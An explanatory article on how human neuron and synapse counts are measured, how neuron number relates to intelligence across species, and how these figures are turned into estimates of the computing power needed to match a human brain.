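# Neuron and synapse counts as a yardstick for brain-equivalent AI

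## How many neurons and synapses does a human brain have, and how are they counted?

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that receive, combine and pass on its signals, and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The brain is the only working example we can measure to estimate how large an AI system would have to be to match a human mind, and these two counts are the most obvious measures of its size. A tenfold error in the synapse count produces a tenfold error in any estimate of network size or computing power that starts from it.

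### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own signals along a fibre called the axon. Each signal it sends is a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second (Hz). A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how brains learn.

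The cerebral cortex and the cerebellum hold nearly all the brain's neurons. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain's two large hemispheres, and perception, planning and language depend heavily on it. Most of it is neocortex, which some researchers count separately. The cerebellum is a smaller, finely folded structure at the back of the head, best known for helping to coordinate movement.

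An artificial neural network is a computer program whose design loosely follows this arrangement. Each unit multiplies each output it receives from other units by a parameter, a number set during training, and adds up the results. A parameter does roughly the job of a synapse's strength, so people who compare brains with networks tend to match parameters to synapses rather than to neurons. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. Training passes many examples through the network and adjusts the parameters along the way, so the computation required is measured as a total in FLOP. Running the trained network leaves the parameters unchanged, and the usual question is how many FLOP/s it takes to keep up with the task.

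### Counting neurons

The brain's 86 billion neurons are too many to count one by one, so anatomists sample. For most of the subject's history, they sampled thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The modern form of this is stereology, which Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, define as sampling with geometrical probes. The investigator takes systematically spaced sections through a region, counts the cells inside small boxes of known volume, and multiplies the resulting density by the region's volume to get the total. In a sample of 94 Danish brains, the men's frontal neocortex averaged 213 cubic centimetres, with 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre, for a total of about 7.8 billion.

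Sampling is the hard part of counting neurons, because they are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others. A sampling scheme that works for one well-defined region becomes very laborious for the whole brain. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, published a method called the isotropic fractionator, which avoids this problem by making the tissue uniform before sampling it.

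*The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes how to count the cells in a brain. The technician hardens the brain in a fixative, cuts it into its main parts, dices these into portions of about a gram, and grinds each portion in a glass tube with a detergent solution. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, so after ten to thirty minutes the tube holds a suspension of loose nuclei. The method's only assumption is that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, which makes the number of nuclei equal to the number of cells. A dye called DAPI, which binds to DNA, makes the nuclei glow blue under ultraviolet light. The technician tops up the suspension to a known volume, shakes it until the nuclei are evenly spread, draws four small samples, and counts the nuclei in a fixed volume of each. If the standard deviation of the four counts reaches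 15% of their average, the technician shakes the suspension again and draws more samples.

That count includes all cells. To find the neurons among them, the technician treats another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron but not in other brain cells. The technician then checks at least 500 nuclei to see what share carry the antibody.

In an invented example with numbers close to those for human cortex, a one-gram piece makes 50 millilitres of suspension, and the four samples average 125 nuclei per 0.0001 millilitre. That is 1.25 million nuclei per millilitre, or 62.5 million in the tube. If 105 of 500 nuclei carry the NeuN label, 21% of the cells are neurons, so the piece held about 13 million neurons. The cerebral cortex of an adult man, including white matter, weighs around 1,233 grams. If every gram were like this one, the cortex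 would contain 77 billion cells, 16 billion of them neurons.

The method misses some neurons because NeuN does not label them all, including the Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. There are only about 28 million Purkinje cells, so missing them barely changes the total. Grinding is a more serious concern because it may break some nuclei and so lower the count, a risk raised in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*. Any errors in the earlier dissection also carry into the count. *Total Number Is Important*, a defence of stereology, adds that homogenising a brain destroys all information about how its cells were arranged. Anatomists need that information, but it isn't needed to count the cells.

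*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) compared the methods in the primary visual cortex of a single chimpanzee, using the fractionator on the right hemisphere and stereology on the left. The fractionator gave 998 million cells and 652 million neurons, and stereology gave 961 million and 695 million. An automated counter run on the same suspensions as the fractionator gave 1,016 million and 665 million. These counts agree well, though they come from one animal and the stereology was done on the opposite hemisphere from the other two. Herculano-Houzel cites this comparison and another by Bahney and von Bartheld as the work of two independent groups, but members of both groups later wrote about the fractionator with her, so they are not complete outsiders.

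### From 100 billion to 86 billion

Until 2009, textbooks usually stated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, the supporting cells of nervous tissue. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, write that these figures were believed for half a century. Nobody has found a measurement they were based on. Goriely (2025), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that published neuron counts ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and that the literature settled on 100 billion around 1991 for no reason he can find.

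Lent had a personal stake in the number, having called his own textbook *One Hundred Billion Neurons*. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have* he recalls that a postdoc in his laboratory then asked what the evidence was, and that a search of the literature turned up no sound experimental support, only estimates running from 75 to 125 billion. An informal survey of senior neuroscientists in 2007 went the same way. As Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports, most of them thought the matter settled and none could cite an original source. "It's just hearsay," she told BrainFacts, in *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*

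Williams and Herrup had already published a better figure in 1988, though few people seem to have noticed. They added up partial counts and reached about 85 billion neurons: 12 to 15 billion in the forebrain, 70 billion in the cerebellum and under a billion in the brainstem.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in a group led by Lent and Herculano-Houzel, published the first count of a whole human brain in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*. They used the fractionator on the brains of four men who had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 without neurological disease or cognitive impairment. Each brain took four to six weeks. The brains averaged 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion other cells (mean ± standard deviation). The other cells include those of the blood vessels as well as glia, so glia cannot outnumber neurons by much, let alone by ten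 to one.

| Part of the brain | Share of mass | Neurons (billions) | Other cells (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 60.8 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 16.0 |
| Everything else counted | 8% | 0.7 | 7.7 |

The cortex makes up four fifths of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons. The cerebellum has 80%, nearly all of them granule cells, which are very small. This split matters more for what follows than the total number of neurons.

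Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, does not dispute the method. His complaint is about what anyone can conclude from four brains. Azevedo and colleagues published the lowest count, the highest, the mean and the standard deviation, which is enough to work out all four values: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. For a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the population mean is

mean ± t × s/√n,

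where s is the standard deviation, n the number of brains and t a factor that grows as samples shrink (3.18 for n = 4). The margin comes to 13 billion, so the average male brain could have anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. The original paper contains a further reason for caution, which Goriely does not take up. Azevedo and colleagues say that they kept the 71-year-old's brain in the analysis because its cell count resembled the others. Choosing a case by its result makes the spread look narrower than it may be.

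Goriely's second objection is harder to answer. In 2013 Lent's group used the same technique on the brains of five women who had died aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment, and found 62 to 72 billion neurons, with a mean of 67 billion. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men. Goriely finds none of the possible explanations sufficient. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509, and scaling in proportion to weight would raise the women's mean to about 79 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. Ageing seems to remove few neurons, and sex alone should make no difference between brains of equal weight. He also allows for undetected errors that vary between laboratory runs.

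In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) replies that brains are difficult to work with after death and defends the cell markers. He keeps the figure but recommends using it with caution. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld replied too, arguing that it would be absurd to say that every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, that people vary, and that rough averages are still worth having. The Danish stereology gives this some support, since the neocortex alone ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion neurons across those 94 people. But if individual variation explained the difference between the two small groups, the counts within each group should also have varied widely, and they varied only moderately. A systematic difference between the groups, whether in the people or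 in how the tissue was handled, looks more likely than chance.

Stereology also leaves the total uncertain. It gives about 19 billion neurons in the neocortex for women and 23 billion for men, somewhat above the fractionator's 16 billion for the cortex. For the cerebellum, one older study gave 70 billion, almost exactly the fractionator's result, while later ones gave 101 and 109 billion. Adding the higher figures gives a total of 120 to 130 billion neurons for the brain. Eighty-six billion is a fair central estimate, but the true average could be 65 billion or 120 billion without contradicting any careful count. That error is tolerable for sizing an AI, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about synapses.

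### Counting synapses

The fractionator can't be used to count synapses, because the detergent that frees the nuclei destroys the membranes where the synapses are. Ordinary light microscopes are not much help either, because the gap between two neurons at a synapse is about 20 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), well below what they can resolve. Reliable counting requires an electron microscope, and therefore extremely thin sections and very small samples. The fine structure also starts to decay soon after death, so the best-preserved human tissue comes from pieces that surgeons had to remove from living patients for other reasons.

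Every total for the whole cortex is thus a density from a tiny sample multiplied by a large volume. Pakkenberg's group in Copenhagen estimated in 2003 that the neocortex has about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, or about 7,000 per neuron. Walløe and colleagues report lobe volumes that add up to 514 cubic centimetres for men and 437 for women. At the midpoint of about 475,000 cubic millimetres, the Copenhagen total implies a density of roughly 320 million synapses per cubic millimetre.

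In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient to reach the diseased tissue beneath. They imaged thousands of ultrathin sections with an electron microscope and used software to trace cells from one section to the next. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Multiplying that synapse density by the same 475,000 cubic millimetres gives about 7 × 10^13 synapses, half the Copenhagen figure.

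Most of the gap seems to come from how tightly the neurons are packed. Glia outnumbered neurons two to one in the fragment, so it contained at most 19,000 neurons, with about 8,000 synapses each, close to the 7,000 from Copenhagen. The Danish neuron counts, however, imply about 44,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Other estimates are closer to the fragment's density. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of the two species' cortex, gives about 25,700 per cubic millimetre for the human temporal lobe, and the grey matter that Azevedo and colleagues measured had a similar density. Shrinkage probably explains part of the difference. Tissue contracts during laboratory preparation, which raises the density and lowers the volume, and the two effects cancel only if both numbers come from the same preparation. The grey matter of the four Brazilian brains weighed around 630 grams per brain, or a little over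 600 cubic centimetres. Multiplying that volume by the 2024 synapse density gives 9 × 10^13 synapses.

The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, give or take a factor of two. A cubic millimetre of tissue from one lobe of one person with epilepsy cannot narrow that estimate much further.

The cerebellum has many neurons but adds relatively few synapses to the brain's total. A granule cell has about four short dendrites, each of which usually takes its excitatory input from a single incoming fibre. Even 109 billion granule cells with four such inputs each would have only about 4 × 10^11 synapses. The granule cells send their signals to Purkinje cells, which each receive hundreds of thousands of inputs. At 200,000 inputs each, 28 million Purkinje cells add about 6 × 10^12 synapses. Even if each Purkinje cell had five times as many inputs, the cerebellum would still have far fewer synapses than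 the cortex.

Popular accounts give both 10^14 and 10^15 synapses without deriving either figure. *Special Delivery*, Aberlin's article in *The Scientist*, gives a quadrillion (10^15), and *From glowing neurons to newborn memories* (2025) gives 100 trillion (10^14), both with 86 billion neurons. The simplest way to get 10^15 is to multiply the old estimate of 100 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses per neuron. Using 86 billion and 7,000 instead still gives 6 × 10^14. Age may also account for a little of the spread, because young children have denser synapses than adults.

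Multiplying the brain's 86 billion neurons by the number of synapses on a typical cortical neuron overestimates the total, because most neurons aren't cortical. Four in five are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells with only a handful of inputs each. Dividing 1.5 × 10^14 synapses by 86 billion neurons gives an average of about 1,700, but hardly any neurons have close to that number. A typical cortical neuron has four or five times as many, and a granule cell has hundreds of times fewer. Density measurements support a total of 1 to 2 × 10^14 synapses in an adult brain, so an estimate that starts from 10^15 needs some other justification.

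## Does intelligence follow the number of neurons across species?

The human counts are a useful yardstick for AI only if neuron number is related to intelligence. Across animals, the two are loosely correlated. Some of the exceptions are real, and others depend on whose count is right. The correlation also depends on which neurons are included.

### Scaling rules

Researchers who compared species used to have little more than brain weights, and most assumed that two brains of equal weight held about the same number of neurons. The fractionator showed otherwise. Within a group such as the rodents or the primates, brain mass follows neuron number closely enough to fit a scaling rule, a power law of the form

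M = a × N^b,

where M is brain mass, N is the number of neurons, and a and b are constants for that group. Herculano-Houzel gives b as 1.550 for rodents and 1.056 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is therefore about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. The difference comes from the size of the neurons. In bigger rodent brains each neuron, with its dendrites and axon, takes up more room. In primates it takes up about the same room whatever the size of the brain.

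Azevedo and colleagues used the rodent and primate scaling rules to calculate what a brain of 100 billion neurons would weigh. We can roughly repeat the calculation with one animal from each group. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain. A hundred billion is 62.5 times as many, and 62.5^1.550 is about 608, so the enlarged capybara brain would weigh about 46 kg. The capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, and the same calculation with the primate exponent gives 1.7 kg. With the rules fitted to all their species, Azevedo and colleagues got a rodent brain of over 45 kg in a body of 109 tons, and a primate brain of 1.45 kg in a body of 73 kg, which is close to human size.

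The 45 kg figure comes from extending a rule for small brains far beyond their size. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives an exponent of 1.291 for non-primate mammals in general, which would put a brain of 100 billion neurons below 10 kg. The African elephant's brain packs in neurons even more densely. It is about three times the size of a human's and has 257 billion neurons, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. The primate advantage is much clearer in the cerebral cortex, where the exponents are 1.576 for non-primates and 1.087 for primates. By the non-primate rule, a cortex with the human number of neurons would weigh around 20 kg, compared with 1.2 kg for the human cortex.

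The claim that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain is about its cell counts, not how its neurons connect. The primate rule predicts 94 billion neurons for a brain of human weight, and Azevedo and colleagues found 86 billion. The fit is worse for the cortex, where the rule predicts 22 billion and they found 16 billion, or 27% fewer, though some other primates deviate from the rule by similar amounts.

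A separate question is whether humans have large brains for their bodies. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that the human brain is only about 11% larger than expected for a 75-kg primate. Miller, in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, objects that related species are not independent data points, and that including humans in the fitted line hides how far they depart from it. The first objection is fair, but the second seems mistaken because Azevedo and colleagues fitted their lines to nonhuman primates only. After accounting for how species are related and adding fossils, Miller finds that the relation between brain and body size shifted when the human lineage split from other primates, and again with humans and Neanderthals. The same analysis finds that the human neocortex is no larger than expected for the rest of the brain,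 so the human brain can be ordinary in its make-up and still be unusually large for the body.

### The Human Advantage

In *The Human Advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel bases a theory of intelligence on these counts. Her theory replaces an older explanation that used the encephalization quotient, a species' brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest quotient of any mammal, between 7 and 8. But capuchins score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Deaner and colleagues found in a 2007 meta-analysis that absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability among nonhuman primates.

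Brain size is also a poor guide to intelligence when comparing different groups of mammals. A cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's, and a capybara's weighs more than a capuchin's. Neuron counts put these pairs in the order most people would expect. The capuchin, for example, has 1.1 billion neurons in its cortex, while the capybara has 0.3 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes that ability depends on the absolute number of neurons, above all in the cortex. However, the behavioural evidence is thin. She calls the superiority of monkeys over hoofed animals "anecdotally evident", and no test given to both groups supports it.

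The rest of the theory is that only humans got so many neurons because they cooked their food. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she divides the brain's glucose use by its neuron count and finds that mice, rats, squirrels, monkeys, baboons and humans all use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain therefore use 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of what the body uses. An ape with a large body already spends much of its day feeding, and the 60 billion extra neurons that separate a human from an orangutan-sized ancestor would need another 360 kilocalories a day. Blanding (2017) reports in *Brainiac*, a profile of her, that she estimates humans on a wild, raw diet would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. Cooking removed this limit because cooked food takes less chewing and the body absorbs more of it. The idea builds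 on the work of Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist, who told Blanding that he had not made the connection to the brain's fuel needs himself.

Cooking could plausibly have supplied the energy for more neurons, but the claim that it did so historically is much less secure. Estimates for extinct species, based on skull volumes and the primate rule, give 62 billion neurons for *Homo erectus* and 76 to 90 billion for later humans and Neanderthals. The chapter credits cooking with a "near doubling" after *Homo erectus*, though going from 62 to 86 billion is an increase of about 40%. Eating more meat, or pounding it with stone tools, might also have improved the diet, and calorie calculations alone can't show whether these changes or cooking were responsible.

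The table gives counts for the cortex, or in birds for the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to it.

| Animal | Neurons in cortex or pallium (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 | counted |
| Gorilla, orangutan | about 9 | estimated |
| Chimpanzee | 6 to 8 | estimated |
| African elephant | 5.6 | counted in one animal |
| Macaques, baboon | 1 to 3 | counted |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 1.9 | counted |
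| Raven | 1.2 | counted |
| Capuchin monkey | 1.1 | counted |
| Capybara | 0.3 | counted |

*The elephant brain in numbers* gives the elephant figure and most of the ape figures. The lower chimpanzee figure is Herculano-Houzel's own, from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. Olkowicz and colleagues published the bird counts in 2016. The mammals fall in a believable order only because the theory leaves out the cerebellum. With the cerebellum included, the elephant would have three times as many neurons as humans. For anyone who uses the theory as a guide to AI, the relevant human number is therefore 16 billion neurons rather than 86 billion.

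### Whales

The most direct counterexample is the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on ten of these whales and found an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice their figure for humans. They concluded that neuron number cannot explain human superiority. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, derived a neuron-scaling rule for even-toed hoofed mammals, the group from which whales descend. By that rule, a pilot whale should have only about 3 billion neocortical neurons.

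Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the fractionator to count cortical neurons in half the brain of one minke whale, counting 148 blocks of cortex separately. Doubling the total gave 3.2 billion neurons. For a cortex of that weight, the non-primate rule predicts 3.4 billion and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. An earlier stereological study of the same species found 12.8 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the difference to undersampling, because the earlier study counted at most 215 neurons per brain and averaged fewer than one per counting frame.

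This is a good result for the theory, because the prediction came before the count. The explanation of the gap is weaker. Counting only about 200 cells gives an estimate an error of around 7%, but the estimate should be as likely to be too low as too high. Mortensen and colleagues counted about as few neurons per animal, and all ten of their pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. The two methods must therefore differ systematically. The fractionator's antibody may miss many whale neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that both methods roughly agree on the number of other cells, but they could still agree if the antibody missed neurons. The 9.6 billion neurons in dispute are only 7% of all the cells in the minke cortex, so counting them as other cells would hardly change that larger total.

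Neither method ranked the minke whale above humans. The pilot whale did rank above them, with an estimated 37 billion neocortical neurons, but the new study only assumes that its result extends to dolphins, the family that includes pilot whales. Older direct counts in fin whales found at most 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter. At that density, the pilot whale's 1,209 cubic centimetres of neocortex would hold about 8 billion neurons, half the human number. A figure below the human one is therefore more likely than 37 billion, but a fractionator count of a pilot whale would be much better evidence. Even if 37 billion is right, the theory would fail only if we also assume that pilot whales are less intelligent than people, which no shared test has measured.

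### Birds, dinosaurs and tests of ability

Crows and parrots seem to offer the theory's best support. Their brains are small, yet they use tools and solve problems that many larger-brained mammals cannot. *Bird brains* describes the finding that explained this: songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, innovation in birds correlates with the number of pallial neurons, but also with absolute and relative brain size, so the result does not single out neurons as the cause.

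Some of these birds do as well on cognitive tests as animals with far more neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the result in its title, though a raven has 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a chimpanzee has 6 to 8 billion. If the tests measure the same ability in both, a fivefold difference in neurons had little effect on it. It is unclear whether the wiring of bird brains makes up for having fewer neurons. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the long-reaching pyramidal neurons of mammals and so should need more neurons for the same computation. But *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have an enlarged pathway between forebrain and cerebellum, in addition to their many neurons. Close packing may also help by shortening the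 distance that signals travel. In a comparison of 12 species described in a 2022 WIRED article, which ExpertFile excerpts, neuron density was the best predictor of how finely an animal can tell quantities apart. That study took its neuron figures from Herculano-Houzel's own laboratory.

In 2023 she extended the method to dinosaurs, estimating their neuron numbers from the volume of their braincases. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus* had about as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, and inferred that it had similarly flexible cognition and a similarly long life. Caspar and colleagues replied in 2024 with much lower counts for the large predatory dinosaurs, using revised brain volumes and a different statistical treatment of the family tree. They also rejected the inference from neurons to behaviour. Their criticism of the counts is strong because the estimates depend heavily on which living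 animals supply the scaling rule. Using a bird rule instead of a reptile rule changes the answer greatly, much as using a rodent rule instead of a primate rule does for a brain of 100 billion neurons. The dispute doesn't show that neuron number is irrelevant to intelligence in animals whose neurons have been counted.

### Differences between people

People with bigger brains tend to have slightly higher test scores. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues estimated the correlation at about 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation within families.

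She replies that a rule across species need not hold within one, because the range is far smaller and the variation has different causes. Brain size may not even track neuron number among members of a species, and in her preliminary data on rats it did not. This defence is reasonable, and it makes the 6% a poor test of her theory. Neuron counts in individual people are a bigger problem for the theory. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which the cortical count varied by 100% or more between people, and the lowest value was 7.2 billion, below the estimate for a gorilla. Even if some of the spread is measurement error, having half as many neurons as another person does not seem to come close to halving ability. Neuron number may set a rough range for what a species can do, while other factors determine where individuals fall within it.

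### From primate brains to larger networks

Some AI researchers take encouragement from the primate rule. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen likens strong neural networks to enlarged weak ones, much as human brains resemble enlarged primate brains. On this view, once researchers have a design that works at many sizes, they can keep enlarging it and training it on more data, and new abilities will appear without researchers having to find a new principle for each one.

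Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the same biology in a 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *An observation on self play* recounts that he showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in which the line for humans and their extinct relatives rises more steeply than the line for other mammals. He read the steeper slope as a sign that nature had found another kind of scaling, and suggested that AI had so far discovered only its first. *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver* (2024), an outline of the talk, quotes his forecast that "pre-training as we know it will end". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Sutskever's graph measures something different from Branwen's comparison. The human lineage did depart from the usual relation of brain mass to body mass, as Miller found, but it stayed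 close to the primate relation of brain mass to number of neurons, so the steeper slope does not show that the brain's design changed.

Branwen's argument holds only if the human brain is an enlarged version of an older design, the enlargement is what made humans so much more capable, and artificial networks gain from size in a similar way. The cell counts are evidence only about the first condition, which they support well for large regions of the brain. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* adds that the front of the human cortex, which people often credit with abstract thought, is not disproportionately large either.

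Herculano-Houzel's own work shows that the wiring of the primate cortex changes as it gets bigger, with connections becoming more local. The number of neurons with a long-distance connection through the white matter grows only as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons, so in a cortex with ten times the neurons, the share with such a connection falls by about 30%. This could simply result from the same growth programme running for longer, in which case the argument still holds, or it could be a change in design that matters in its own right.

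Brain development is another reason to doubt that the size of the cortex alone explains human intelligence. Humans have several genes that no other living primate has, and in 2012 Charrier and colleagues found that one of them, SRGAP2C, makes the synapses of mouse neurons mature more slowly and grow more densely. A longer period of learning may have contributed as much as a larger cortex, but humans are the only species with 16 billion cortical neurons, a language and a long childhood, so comparing living species can't separate their effects. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability might rise exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump at a threshold. Either would explain why a cortex with twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's can do so much more, but the theory is hard to test because it allows for a jump of any size.

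Language and culture make the premise look weaker. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children of about two and a half, who already have practically all their cortical neurons. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better on tests of learning from others. Modern humans also lived for most of their history without farming or writing, though their brains were about the present size. Much of what separates an educated adult from an ape is therefore knowledge that many generations built up and passed on. A defender of the premise can answer that only a large brain could absorb all that knowledge. The cultural objection has less force for AI, because training on human writing gives a language model much of the same knowledge.

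Biology cannot establish that artificial networks gain from size as brains do, so the evidence has to come from the networks themselves. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticizes Sutskever's 2024 talk for treating an artificial neuron as equivalent to a biological one and inferring that a ten-layer network could do anything a person does in a tenth of a second. Branwen's argument doesn't need that equivalence, only that networks improve steadily as they get larger. By November 2025 Sutskever thought that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, people have some advantage in how they learn that a network could lack even with as many neurons as the brain.

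## How are the counts turned into an estimate of computing power?

Most estimates of the brain's computing power multiply three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike.

The formula assumes that a synapse computes only when a spike reaches it. It multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses across the whole brain each second by the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate one arrival. Synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one, so the neuron count is usually used only to estimate the synapse count.

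### One formula, many answers

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took 10^14 connections, assumed that each did 200 calculations per second, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

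Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, collects these figures and many others in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people. Others who used the formula include Ralph Merkle in 1989, Robert Freitas in 1996 and Max Tegmark in 2017.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Operations per second |
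|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |

Tegmark, Merkle and Kurzweil all count one operation per spike, so the twentyfold spread between their estimates comes entirely from synapse counts and firing rates. Freitas and Bostrom also differ in their units. Freitas treated a spike as one bit and counted 64 bits as one operation, while Bostrom counted every bit as an operation. This accounts for a factor of 320 between their estimates, and differences in synapse counts and firing rates account for a factor of 500. Everyone in the table made the same basic assumption, so their rough agreement is weak evidence for it.

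The firing rates are the least certain inputs. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. In 2003 Peter Lennie used the cortex's energy consumption to estimate its average firing rate. He calculated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which carries energy inside cells, and that the whole cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute. If 16 billion cortical neurons each fired 100 times a second, they would use 3.8 × 10^21 molecules every second, more than the cortex uses in a minute. Lennie estimated that the average cortical neuron fires at 0.16 Hz, or 0.94 Hz if spikes use as little energy as he thought possible.

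At 1 Hz, Kurzweil's total falls to 10^14 and Bostrom's to 2.5 × 10^15. Density measurements support a count of 10^14 to 2 × 10^14 synapses. With one operation per spike and firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, that count gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 operations per second.

### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided counting synapses. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, and chose the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that starts to process what we see. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina is therefore worth

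1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 10^14.

Moravec gave two estimates, 10^13 and 10^14, and later authors cite both. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He then switched to scaling by volume, which gave 10^14, on the grounds that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Carlsmith attributes the higher figure to Moravec's 1988 book, apparently by mistake, since the sentence he quotes for the scaling factor is in the 1998 chapter.

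The choice of scale can change the answer by more than that factor of ten. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times heavier and the answer about 4 × 10^12. Scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. The starting figure is also doubtful, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adjusts to changes in brightness and anticipates where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the spikes of real retinal cells use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per optic nerve fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling those figures up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Nobody has shown that a working artificial retina would need networks that large, so Carlsmith treats them as only weak evidence for a high figure.

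### How much detail to simulate

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to run a copy of its workings on a computer. Their estimates depended on the level of detail. A model of whole populations of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of spiking neurons 10^18, a simulation of the brain's metabolism 10^25, and a simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on the subject thought the right level lay between spiking neurons and metabolism, but people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a neutral sample.

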